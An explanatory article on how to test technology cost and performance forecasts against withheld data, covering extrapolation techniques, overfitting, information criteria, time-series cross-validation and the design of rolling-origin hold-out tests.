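# Testing technology performance forecasts on withheld data: hold-out validation and error measures

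## What a technology performance forecast is and what it means to test one

A technology performance forecast is an estimate of how well a technology will perform, or how much it will cost, at a stated later date. A lamp maker might want to forecast how much light a watt of electricity will yield in five years, and an energy ministry might want to forecast the price of solar panels in 2040. Climate policy relies heavily on such estimates. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, note that the estimated cost of holding greenhouse gases to a given concentration depends strongly on assumptions about future technical progress.

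Forecasters mainly either ask experts or extend the record of past performance. One way to ask experts is the Delphi method, a questionnaire procedure from the 1950s that brings a panel towards agreement. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, call the second approach trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a curve to historical data and continues it past the last data point. Because an extrapolation follows an explicit rule, anyone can apply the same rule to an older stretch of the record and see how accurate its forecasts would have been. A test evaluates this repeatable rule, called a *technique*, more than any single forecast.

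### Measures of performance

Extrapolating a technology's performance requires a numerical measure of it. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied six product markets and picked for each the attribute on which rival technologies mainly competed, such as lumens per watt (visible light per unit of power) for lighting, bytes per square inch for computer storage, and watt-hours per kilogram for car batteries. For each year they recorded the best value that any product on sale had reached. Other researchers track unit cost, which has the advantage of existing for almost everything. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the cost of a watt of solar capacity as $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. After adjusting for inflation, the cost fell by a factor of about 2,330.

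Any single measure of a technology leaves out some of its attributes. A computer, for example, has speed, storage, size and price. Nagy and colleagues add that even the "unit" in unit cost can change over time, since a transistor on a modern chip is different from the separate component of the 1950s. Farmer and Lafond's price series for television sets doesn't capture the large improvement in quality over the same period. The most important attribute can also change. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed on resolution until flat screens made it possible to compete on compactness.

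A forecast can predict its measure accurately and still mislead the person who relies on it. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the cost of a solar module at about 260 dollars per kilowatt in 2023, while the rest of the installation (mounting, wiring, labour, permits) cost between 300 and 900 dollars per kilowatt depending on the country. Leaving out the other costs matters more for wind, because turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980 while the remaining costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Even a perfect forecast of turbine costs would therefore overstate how fast wind power gets cheaper.

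### The logarithmic scale

The solar figures are hard to read on an ordinary chart because an axis tall enough for 256 dollars leaves the most recent decades flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale spaces values by their ratio, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. A cost that falls by the same percentage every year then drops by the same distance every year, which makes a straight line that is steeper when the cost falls faster.

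Small differences in slope compound into large differences in outcome. Sood and colleagues point out that two versions of Moore's law circulate, one with performance doubling every 18 months and the other every year. Over ten years, the first gives a hundredfold improvement and the second more than a thousandfold. Forecast errors also look small on a logarithmic scale. On a chart that spans a factor of a thousand, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two sits only a short distance from the true value.

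### Four common techniques

The *exponential trend* takes its popular name from Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on leading chips had been doubling about every year. The generalised Moore's law applies the same shape to any technology and lets the rate differ from one to the next:

$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the cost in year $t$, $p_0$ is the cost at the start, and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. If $\mu$ is −0.105, costs fall 10% a year. Taking logarithms gives $\log p_t = \log p_0 + \mu t$, the straight line from the last section, which forecasters usually estimate by ordinary regression. The same formula describes rising performance when $\mu$ is positive.

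*Wright's law*, also called the experience curve or learning curve, goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It replaces the calendar with cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

$$C = aX^{-b}$$

The experience curve $C = aX^{-b}$ relates unit cost $C$ to cumulative production $X$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of $X$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so with $b = 0.32$ every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is that producers learn from experience. To forecast cost with the curve, a forecaster must first forecast production. When Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the curve on past data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, they used the production that actually followed. This is a reasonable way to test the relationship, but it is easier than the task a planner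 faces.

When cumulative production grows exponentially, as $X_t = X_0 e^{gt}$, Wright's law reduces to Moore's law, with cost falling exponentially at the rate $bg$. Nagy and colleagues examined 62 technologies and found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every one, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart. Their forecasts diverge only when that growth slows. For solar electricity in 2050, Baumgärtner and Farmer get about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour from the exponential trend and 12 to 15 dollars from Wright's law under plausible decarbonisation scenarios. They expect growth to slow because, at present rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036.

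An *S-curve* adds a ceiling. Its best-known form is the logistic:

$$Y_t = \frac{L}{1 + c\,e^{-kt}}$$

$Y_t$ is performance in year $t$, $L$ is the upper limit, $k$ is the speed of the climb, and $c$ sets when the climb happens. In the theory behind the formula, as Sood and colleagues summarise it, progress is slow while engineers master a new technology, quickens as money and researchers arrive, and slows again when the technology nears a physical limit or firms move their investment elsewhere. Forecasting from early data is difficult because, while $c\,e^{-kt}$ is still much larger than 1, the formula is almost exactly $(L/c)\,e^{kt}$, an exponential. Data from those years determine the ratio $L/c$ but reveal very little about $L$ itself, which is the reason for choosing an S-curve, so curves with very different upper limits fit about equally well.

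The *random walk with drift* resembles the exponential trend but treats surprises differently. Writing $y_t$ for the logarithm of cost,

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock. Under the exponential trend a bad year is a passing departure from a fixed line. Under the random walk the shock stays, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecast for $h$ years ahead is therefore the latest value plus $h$ times the estimated drift. Nagy and colleagues' own solar forecast shows the practical difference. Solar costs had risen in the years before they made it, partly because materials had become dearer, and their fitted trend line ran well below the last observed cost. Their forecast accordingly dropped sharply in its first year. A random walk would have started from the last observed cost.

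Farmer and Lafond separate the error of a random-walk forecast into the accumulated effect of future shocks, which nobody can foresee, and the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats for every year ahead. Both grow as the forecast looks further ahead, so a claim about a technique's accuracy means little unless it states how many years ahead the technique was forecasting.

### The vocabulary of testing, on a small example

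A hypothetical lamp technology has eight yearly values, in lumens per watt. A tester withholds the last three, forecasts them by applying a random walk with drift to the first five, and compares the forecasts with the withheld values.

| Year | Actual value | Role | Forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | fitting | | |
| 2 | 49 | fitting | | |
| 3 | 56 | fitting | | |
| 4 | 69 | fitting | | |
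| 5 | 80 | fitting (origin) | | |
| 6 | 94 | hold-out | 95.1 | −1.1 |
| 7 | 106 | hold-out | 113.1 | −7.1 |
| 8 | 119 | hold-out | 134.5 | −15.5 |

Years 1 to 5 are the *fitting data*, which the tester uses to choose and estimate the technique. Years 6 to 8 are the *hold-out data*, which the tester uses only to score the forecasts. Year 5 is the *forecast origin*, the date at which the tester pretends to be making the forecasts. The *horizon* is the time from the origin to the date forecast, so the forecast for year 8 has a horizon of three years. Performance doubled between years 1 and 5, a growth rate of 18.9% a year, so the technique multiplies the year 5 value, 80, by 1.189 for each year of the horizon.

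The *forecast error* is the actual value minus the forecast. A negative error here means that the lamps turned out worse than forecast. For costs, a negative error would be good, because the technology turned out cheaper than forecast. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* uses the terms "training data" and "test data" for the two parts of the record, and many papers use "in-sample" and "out-of-sample".

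Growth in the hidden years slowed from about 17% to 12%. That could be the upper bend of an S-curve or noise, and three values are too few to tell which.

### Three things called accuracy

People who call a technique accurate may mean any of three things.

They may mean that its curve lies close to the data used to draw it. In the example, a curve that doubles every four years passes exactly through years 1 and 5 and misses the three values between them by at most 1.7 lumens per watt. These differences, called residuals, are a poor guide to forecast errors. The error in year 8 is nine times the largest residual. The forecaster chose the curve after seeing the values used to fit it, and a curve with enough adjustable parts can pass through all of those values and still forecast badly, which is called overfitting.

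Or they may mean accuracy in a *hindcast*, a forecast of past dates that uses only data from before its origin. The three errors in the table come from a hindcast. Farmer and Lafond prefer this kind of test because it measures predictive power directly and follows the same steps as a real forecast. It is also quick, since the outcomes are already known and the tester can repeat it from many origins. Its weakness is that hindsight can influence the tester's choices. Someone who knows that solar power became cheap may choose the technology, measure or technique with that in mind, even while keeping the withheld data out of the calculation.

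The third meaning is the accuracy of an *advance forecast*, one published before the outcome existed and so free of hindsight. For example, Farmer and Lafond expected the cost of solar modules to keep falling at the historical rate, about 10% a year, and put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. At that rate, the 2013 cost of 0.82 dollars a watt would fall to about 0.29 dollars in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer's figure for that year is 0.26 in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in 2013 dollars. That is a good result at a ten-year horizon, but it covers one technology and one date, and solar was already the best-known success of cost extrapolation. By contrast, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond cite them as a warning about expert opinion.

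Advance forecasts are the best evidence of how well a technique works, and the scarcest. A ten-year forecast takes ten years to score, and by then the people who needed the result have already decided whether to trust the technique. Most of what we know about these techniques therefore comes from hindcasts.

### What "credible" means

A forecasting technique is *credible* for a given purpose when there is evidence that its errors at the required horizon are small enough for the decision at hand and smaller than those of a simple *benchmark forecast*, such as "no change". Armstrong (2001) supports both requirements in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, saying that forecasters should ideally evaluate methods in the situations where they will use them, and should test them against reasonable alternatives.

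This is stricter than some usage. Tsai and colleagues required a hold-out sample and an error measure for including a study in their review because, they argued, these demonstrate a technique's credibility, but a technique can be tested this way and perform badly. The requirement is not trivial, since only 25 of the 327 papers whose full text they examined met all their conditions.

The lamp forecast meets one half of the definition because it beats a no-change forecast, but it may fail the other half because its errors may be too large for some uses. A no-change forecast of 80 lumens per watt would have missed the hidden years by 14, 26 and 39 lumens per watt, far more than the random walk with drift did. Suppose an engineer in year 5 is planning the lighting for a large hall that will need a million lumens in year 8. The lamps would draw 7.4 kilowatts at the forecast 134.5 lumens per watt,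 but 8.4 kilowatts at the actual 119. That is about 13% more, enough to overload a circuit with 10% spare capacity. The same forecast is good enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether lamps will pass 100 lumens per watt by year 8.

Real comparisons can produce the same mixed result. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues that compared expert forecasts and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws with the realised costs of six energy technologies. Overall, the two laws were more accurate than the experts. But all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall, so a planner who chose the better method would still generally have budgeted too much.

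## Why a close fit to past data does not show that a technique can forecast

In the lamp example, the forecast error in year 8 was nine times the largest residual. Gaps like this are common. A curve may fit past data closely because it has enough parameters to follow the noise, because the forecaster tried many curves and kept the one that fitted best, or because the process behind the data had not yet changed.

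### Extra parameters absorb noise

Each year's figure for a technology combines an underlying trend with noise, such as measurement error or a temporary problem with materials. Fitting a curve minimises the residuals but cannot separate the trend from the noise. A curve with more parameters gets closer to the data partly by bending towards the noise. The noise in later years is different, so those bends add to the forecast error.

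Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in a *Comment* on a paper by the econometrician Francis Diebold, work out the size of this effect for ordinary regression. Suppose a model of the right form has $k$ parameters, and the noise in each of $n$ observations has variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of squared errors then averages

$$(n-k)\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ on the fitting data}, \qquad (n+k)\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ on new data.}$$

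With the true parameter values, both sums would average $n\sigma^2$. Each parameter the forecaster estimates therefore lowers the sum of squared residuals by $\sigma^2$ on average and raises the sum of squared prediction errors by the same amount. With ten observations and a two-parameter model that is already correct, adding three unnecessary parameters cuts the average squared residual by 37.5% and raises the average squared prediction error by 25%.

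The same effect makes error bars too narrow when forecasters base them on the residuals. A common shortcut is to draw a band that extends about twice the typical residual on either side of the extended curve, hoping to capture 95% of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster does this with a straight line fitted to ten yearly values and extended five years. Even if the true trend is a straight line and the noise is independent from year to year, the band will contain the outcome only about 73% of the time, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance.

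The band is much worse if the data follow a random walk with drift, in which shocks persist. A line fitted to ten years of such data partly follows the walk's random movements, so the average squared residual is only 0.64 times the variance of one yearly shock. The next five yearly shocks together have five times the variance of one shock, so the supposed 95% band contains the outcome at most about half the time.

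### The choice among many curves is itself a fit

Counting parameters does not help if the forecaster tried many models and reported only the best. Suppose ten techniques are equally good and their scores on the past data differ only by luck. The best of the ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average, and none of that advantage will carry over to new data. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses this bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

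Armstrong had an imaginary analyst, Tom Swift, explain the sales of "caribou chips" in 31 countries using 30 candidate variables. All the data came from a table of random digits. Swift kept the eight variables that looked statistically significant, removed three outliers and reached an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.85, meaning that his model seemed to account for 85% of the variation in sales. Adjusted $R^2$ includes a penalty for the number of variables in the model, but the penalty was based only on the eight that Swift kept, not the 22 that he tried and dropped.

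Hansen and Timmermann measured the effect in a simulation with 50 observations and predictors that had no connection to the outcome. They looked for the set of four predictors that most improved on a model with none. When only four predictors were available, the improvement passed the usual 5% threshold for significance in 5% of runs, as it should. With 25 available, it passed in more than 70%. On new data, they had to try 4,845 sets of four before the best had even a 5% chance of passing.

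Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, counted 29 models that the literature recommended for forecasting technology. They generated artificial data from known models and tried to identify the source model from the data. They could identify a broad class of models, grouped by when growth begins to slow, more easily than the best model within that class. Averaging the forecasts of several models tended to give better results than using the individual models.

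### Different curves can share a past

Even data without noise may be consistent with more than one forecast. The table compares an exponential trend, $e^{0.5t}$, with two logistic curves that have the same starting value and growth-rate parameter but level off at different ceilings.

| $t$ | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential divided by lower logistic |
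|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 148 | 146 | 129 | 1.15 |
| 14 | 1,097 | 988 | 523 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 957 | 23.0 |

The ratio in the last column equals $0.999 + e^{0.5t}/1000$. At $t=6$ it is about 2% above 1, so a forecaster whose measurements are accurate to within 5% cannot tell the three curves apart, and all three would fit well. Their forecasts for $t=20$, however, are about 1,000, 7,000 and 22,000. By $t=14$ the difference is obvious, but by then the lower logistic has passed half its ceiling.

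Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argue that this is a general problem with S-curves, also known as sigmoids. (Their Armstrong is Stuart Armstrong, not the author of *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*.) They conclude that S-curve forecasts tend to be poor unless the data extend past the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. The reason is clearest when the logistic curve appears as a rule for growth:

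$$\frac{dY}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{Y}{L}\right)Y$$

The damping term in brackets slows growth as performance $Y$ approaches the ceiling $L$. This term is still close to 1 in early data, so those data can be used to estimate the growth rate $k$ but provide little information about $L$. Data from after the inflection point provide information about $L$ but little about $k$.

Three perfectly accurate values are in principle enough to determine a logistic curve, but only if the process really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe another S-curve whose damping term stays at exactly 1 until performance reaches half the ceiling. Growth is purely exponential up to that point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from this phase would not determine the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to those data would still give an estimate of the ceiling $L$, but the estimate would come from the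 formula and not from the data.

They also ran a simulation in which they sampled a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 at five evenly spaced times before the inflection point and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 (standard deviation 0.14) when they treated the growth rate as unknown, and 1.04 (standard deviation 0.19) when they supplied the correct rate.

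These averages overstate how well the data located the ceiling. The estimation started by assuming that all ceilings between 0 and 2 were equally likely. The true ceiling was 1, the middle of that range, so even completely uninformative data would have produced the right average. Three of the five true values were also smaller than the standard deviation of the noise. Sandberg and colleagues used the simulation to show that knowing the growth rate can help, and it does show that, but it is not good evidence that five early points can locate a ceiling.

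Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases accumulated. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the current date. Early estimates of the ceiling likewise tend towards twice the current level, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. A forecaster who used such a fit to predict that growth was about to slow would have made the same prediction at every earlier date. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in quickly.

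Sandberg and colleagues' real cases fit this pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, while production has kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by the following year the count was at least ten times that. These cases don't show how often S-curves fail, because Sandberg and colleagues chose them as examples of failure. Some of the oil forecasters did not fit S-curves directly, and the epidemic models left out later waves of infection.

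### The process may change

The later waves point to a different problem. A model can describe the past correctly and still fail because something new happens, and a change that has not started cannot affect any measure of fit. Sandberg and colleagues describe an epidemic in two groups, with 10% and 90% of the population, that differ in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different versions of this epidemic produced the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so any method that used only the early counts would have given the same forecast for both. Sandberg and colleagues see the same risk in the spread of new technologies, where the first buyers may behave differently from later ones.

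Hiding part of the record is only a partial remedy, because it tests a technique against changes that happened during the hidden years but not against changes still to come. In a 2003 working paper for the European Central Bank, Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian showed that when a process changes in a way that none of the candidate models allows for, choosing a model by either hold-out error or penalised fit can produce worse forecasts than the best candidate would.

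### How well fit predicts forecast accuracy

Armstrong reviewed the evidence on whether the techniques that fit past data best usually forecast best, and advised against using fit to choose between techniques for time series.

In 1945, the economist Milton Friedman built a regression model to predict how long alloys for turbine blades would survive at high temperature. The model had a high $R^2$ and did well on all the relevant statistics. Friedman used it to design two new alloys, which the model predicted would last several hundred hours. In the laboratory, both broke in less than four hours. The winner's curse may have been part of the problem, since he recommended those alloys because the model's predictions for them were so good.

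Friedman's data were not a time series, but the time-series studies Armstrong cites are consistent with Friedman's experience. Ferber (1956) fitted seven models of total US savings to data from 1923 to 1940 and used them to forecast 1947 to 1949. A model's fit had little to do with its forecast accuracy, although a world war separated the two periods. Mayer (1975) examined 99 comparisons from economics journals and also found that fit was a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Elliott and Baier (1979) explained past interest rates with an $R^2$ as high as 0.996, but a forecast of no change was more accurate one month ahead.

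The largest study, Pant and Starbuck (1990), ranked 13 forecasting methods on 1,001 series, once by fit and once by forecast accuracy. With percentage errors, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 for forecasts one period ahead and only 0.2 for forecasts six periods ahead. With squared errors, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.16. The weaker correlation at longer horizons is a problem for technology forecasters, who usually want to forecast many years ahead. Data on fighter aircraft show the same gap between fit and forecast accuracy, as does a formula from the economist William Nordhaus that fitted technology costs well but forecast them badly.

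Armstrong doesn't conclude that fit is worthless. A model that explains none of the past variation is unlikely to forecast well, so fit can be used to rule out such models.

### The objection that hold-out tests waste data

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, accepts that overfitting is a problem but denies that withholding data is a good way to deal with it. He co-invented the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether one set of forecasts beat another by more than luck would explain. He objects to researchers splitting their data and using tests of this kind to choose between models. With 20 yearly values, for example, withholding eight leaves only twelve for estimating the models and only eight for judging them. Diebold argues that discarding information like this must do some harm, and that better methods use the whole record for both estimating and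 judging models.

He can prove this for simple cases. Suppose one linear model is a special case of another, the larger one is true and the noise is normally distributed. Then the classical F-test, which compares the two models' residuals over the full record, is the most powerful test available, meaning that it detects a real difference most often for a given rate of false alarms. Bayesian statistics leads to the same recommendation, because it bases every conclusion on all the observed data.

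When there are many models to compare, forecasters can correct the fit for the number of parameters. The two best-known corrections are the Akaike and Schwarz information criteria:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ell, \qquad \text{SIC} = k\ln n - 2\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the observed data, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. For regression models, using AIC amounts to multiplying the average squared residual by $e^{2k/n}$, and using SIC amounts to multiplying it by $n^{k/n}$. With 20 observations, a curve with five parameters scores better than one with two only if its average squared residual is at least 26% lower under AIC, or 36% lower under SIC. The AIC penalty is designed to offset exactly the gap between the fit to old data and the fit to new data that Hansen and Timmermann calculate.

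In a related argument, Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, suggest that a hold-out test may be too weak to detect a real relationship between one variable and another it helps to predict. Economists often find such a relationship in the full record, fail to confirm it on withheld data and conclude that it was never real. Inoue and Kilian show that, with the correct significance thresholds, both kinds of test produce equally few false alarms in large samples. In their simulations without any search among models, the full-record tests were better at detecting a real relationship wherever they split the data. When the simulations included a search and adjusted thresholds, the full-record tests mostly remained better, though one type sometimes lost to a hold-out test that updated its estimates every period.

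They also point out that hold-out data do not stop a researcher from changing the model and trying again after a disappointing score on the withheld years. Diebold adds that the researcher can try different places to split the record and choose a favourable one.

### When each side is right

Hansen and Timmermann defend hold-out tests, but in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* they show that hold-out comparisons of regression models amount to tests of the models' parameters, which conventional methods could carry out with greater power. Diebold, like Inoue and Kilian, has the stronger argument if the question is whether a relationship exists.

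But a forecaster usually wants to know how large the errors will be when a technique has to estimate its parameters from a limited record. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a test on the full record may correctly detect that a technology has a ceiling, but a forecast that ignores the ceiling may still do better for the next five years because any estimate of the ceiling's height is so poor. *Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* (2014) makes this point mathematically for regressions with many predictors relative to the number of observations. In that setting, a hold-out test can check claims about a fitted model's future accuracy, but standard full-record tests can't.

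Another reason to test forecasts on withheld data is that AIC depends on the log-likelihood, which depends on an assumption about the noise, and AIC measures only how well a model would describe more data of the same kind. Technology forecasters often fit a trend as if each year's noise were independent and then extend it by a decade. If shocks actually persist, the log-likelihood is wrong and so is the AIC. A ten-year hindcast measures the ten-year error directly, without that assumption. The fact that every model of technological change is probably wrong is not enough reason by itself to prefer hold-out tests, because AIC is meant to find the best approximation when the true process is not among the candidates, which Diebold agrees is surely always the case. Inoue and Kilian leave open whether hold-out tests have advantages when models are misspecified or change gradually.

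The people who build models may also search for a good fit and exaggerate what they found. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2011) argue in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* that a policymaker can discourage this by keeping some of the data back, though they agree that an ideal statistician would use all of it.

Full-record methods are better when the record is long, the process is stable, the noise assumptions are believable and the aim is to find which model is closer to the truth. For a technology forecast five or ten years ahead, these conditions rarely all hold, and a hindcast at that horizon is better evidence. The forecaster can still use the withheld data by re-estimating the chosen technique on the full record before making the real forecast.

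Withholding data is still a serious problem when records are short. Hiding five of ten yearly values leaves very little to estimate a trend from, and *Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* warns that long hold-out periods can favour simple benchmarks too much. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting results on both the earlier data and the hidden data. They consider a good score on hidden data more likely to be luck if the same model fitted the earlier data badly.

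A hold-out test gives less protection against overfitting if the withheld data were also used to choose the model. Clark (2000), in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, simulated researchers who searched through ten irrelevant variables and kept those that looked significant. They kept at least one in nearly 70% of runs. Clark then applied four tests to the last 20 of 120 observations. When the search had used only the first 100 observations, the tests wrongly confirmed the chosen variables in 5% to 20% of those runs, depending on the test. When the search had used all 120, they did so in 22% to 51%.

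## Setting up the test: what to withhold and how to keep later information out

A forecaster can run many hold-out tests on the same record, and some are much easier to pass than others. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, observed that researchers had thought about which series to forecast and how to measure errors, but had not formally analysed how to set up the test. This made their studies hard to replicate or compare. Later guides still use much of his vocabulary for these design choices.

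### Splitting the record by date

Testing a claim about the future calls for splitting the data by date, as in the lamp example. Many other fields instead use *K-fold cross-validation*. The tester shuffles the data, divides them into K parts (five, for example), fits the model to all but one part and scores it on the part left out, then repeats this until each part has been used once as the test set. This uses every observation for both fitting and testing, which helps when data are scarce.

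When the data follow a trend, however, a random split tests how well a method fills gaps rather than how well it forecasts. Suppose the lamp tester hides only year 7. The values on either side are 94 and 119 lumens per watt, and growth at a constant percentage rate between them gives 105.8 for year 7, almost exactly the true value of 106. The forecast from year 5 was 113.1. The gap-filling estimate is closer because it uses the year 8 value, which already reflects the slowdown in growth.

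Some forecasters still defend cross-validation. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six ways of selecting models on artificial and real series. They found no practical harm from breaking the order of the data, and cross-validation selected models more robustly than a test on the end of the series did. They recommended blocked cross-validation, in which each part of the data is an unbroken stretch of time.

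Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that even ordinary cross-validation is valid for some models. The model must be purely autoregressive, predicting each value only from the values just before it, and its errors must be uncorrelated. If the model has captured all the dependence between neighbouring values, only noise remains, so it doesn't matter whether the withheld values come before or after the fitting data. But Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that this result covers only stationary series, whose average level and variability stay the same over time.

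In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) tested how much this restriction matters. They compared 11 ways of using the first 70% of a series to estimate the size of a model's errors on the remaining 30%, across 62 real series. On the 31 stationary series, ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank. On the other 31, it was among the worst, and the best methods were hold-out tests that kept the data in date order. Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the errors.

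Most of those series had thousands of values, and the task was always to forecast the next one, so the results may not carry over exactly to 20 yearly values and a ten-year horizon. But a technology's cost or performance usually has a strong trend, and cross-validation did badly on series like that.

For short records, testing the same technique on many technologies is better than cross-validating it on yearly growth rates. Converting a record to growth rates could remove the trend, and Hewamalage and colleagues accept cross-validation after such a conversion if the result is stationary. They also generally recommend cross-validation for short series. For technology forecasts, however, assuming that growth rates are stationary means assuming that the long-run rate of progress does not change, which is usually the claim under test.

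Armstrong describes another option, backcasting, in which the tester fits a model to recent years and estimates earlier ones. In a 1966 study of basic metal industries by the econometrician Henri Theil, typical errors one year away were about the same in both directions (10.6 backwards and 10.4 forwards). Eight years away, they were 39.8 backwards and 48.2 forwards. Backcasting is riskier with technology curves, because the late years used to fit an S-curve may already include its ceiling.

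### Withholding whole technologies

A split by date tests whether a technique can extend an existing record. A forecaster may instead claim that a rule learned from some technologies will work for a new one with almost no record, such as a new type of battery. To test this, the tester hides all the data for one technology, derives the rule from the others and uses it to forecast the hidden data, then repeats this for each technology in turn.

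The data for the other technologies should also stop at the forecast origin. A recession or an oil shock affects many costs in the same years, so one technology's later record can contain information about another's future. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which could affect every series in a dataset.

Closely related series should be hidden together. Farmer and Lafond removed duplicates from their collection, but their final list still contains two series for low-density polyethylene, a common plastic. This does little harm in their test, which estimates each technology's trend from its own past. But if a tester hid one of the two series and fitted a model to the other, the test would not measure how well the model forecasts a new technology.

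### Matching the horizon to the decision

If a utility needs ten-year forecasts, the test should score ten-year forecasts. A formula that Farmer and Lafond use shows how much the horizon matters. For a random walk with drift whose yearly shocks have variance $K^2$, the average squared error $h$ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. With ten yearly values, and so nine changes, the average squared error is $1.1K^2$ at one year and $21.1K^2$ at ten. The error in the drift accounts for a tenth of the first figure and more than half of the second. A one-year test therefore says little about how well a technique estimates the long-run rate of progress.

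The relative accuracy of techniques can also vary with the horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially at short horizons. A single score averaged over all horizons would hide that variation.

The horizon should account for any delay in the data. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a "one-day-ahead" model that uses statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run it until midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is a same-day model. Similarly, if a technology's average cost for 2025 is published only in mid-2026, a forecast for 2026 that relies on it has a real horizon of about six months.

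### One origin or many

In a *fixed-origin* test, the tester makes all forecasts from one date, called the origin. In a *rolling-origin* test, the tester makes forecasts from one origin, moves it forward, and repeats until the end of the record. The table shows how many forecasts each test gives for a technology with 20 yearly values if the tester wants at least ten of them for fitting.

| Horizon | Fixed origin (year 10) | Rolling origin (years 10 to 19) | Spans that do not overlap |
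|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 years | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All horizons from 1 to 10 | 10 | 55 | |

The six five-year forecasts are weaker evidence than six separate trials because they overlap. The forecasts from years 10 and 11 have four of their five years in common, so one unusual year can affect both. Only the first and last forecasts, which cover years 10 to 15 and years 15 to 20, don't overlap with each other. Rolling the origin doesn't add any ten-year tests, because only the forecast from year 10 ends within the data.

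Tashman recommends rolling origins and several test periods for individual series. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, his criteria are that a test should provide enough forecasts at each horizon and that its result should not depend on one phase of the business cycle. A fixed origin meets neither criterion when there is only one series. A guide from the R Project, which maintains a statistical programming language, adds that a single outlier or sudden shift in level can make a poor model score better than a more suitable one.

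Fixed origins are more secure because the organisers of a forecasting competition can keep the hidden values to themselves until everyone has submitted forecasts. In a rolling test, hidden values join the fitting data as the origin moves, and outsiders may find it hard to verify that the software never used them too early. Rolling tests also need a reasonably long record. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that rolling tests still don't make the best use of the data and may be impractical when data are very scarce.

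When a study pools several technologies, rolling origins give long records more influence because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length. Farmer and Lafond needed six values to make a forecast, which allowed 8,212 forecasts for their 53 technologies. By their counting formula, the 79-year record for US milk accounts for 2,701 of these, about a third, while the eight-year record for the sweetener sorbitol accounts for three. They found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall picture.

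### How much of the past to use

As the origin moves forward, the tester can keep adding years to the fitting data (a *growing window*) or drop the oldest year each time a new one arrives (a *fixed-length window*). According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners prefer a growing window, especially for short series.

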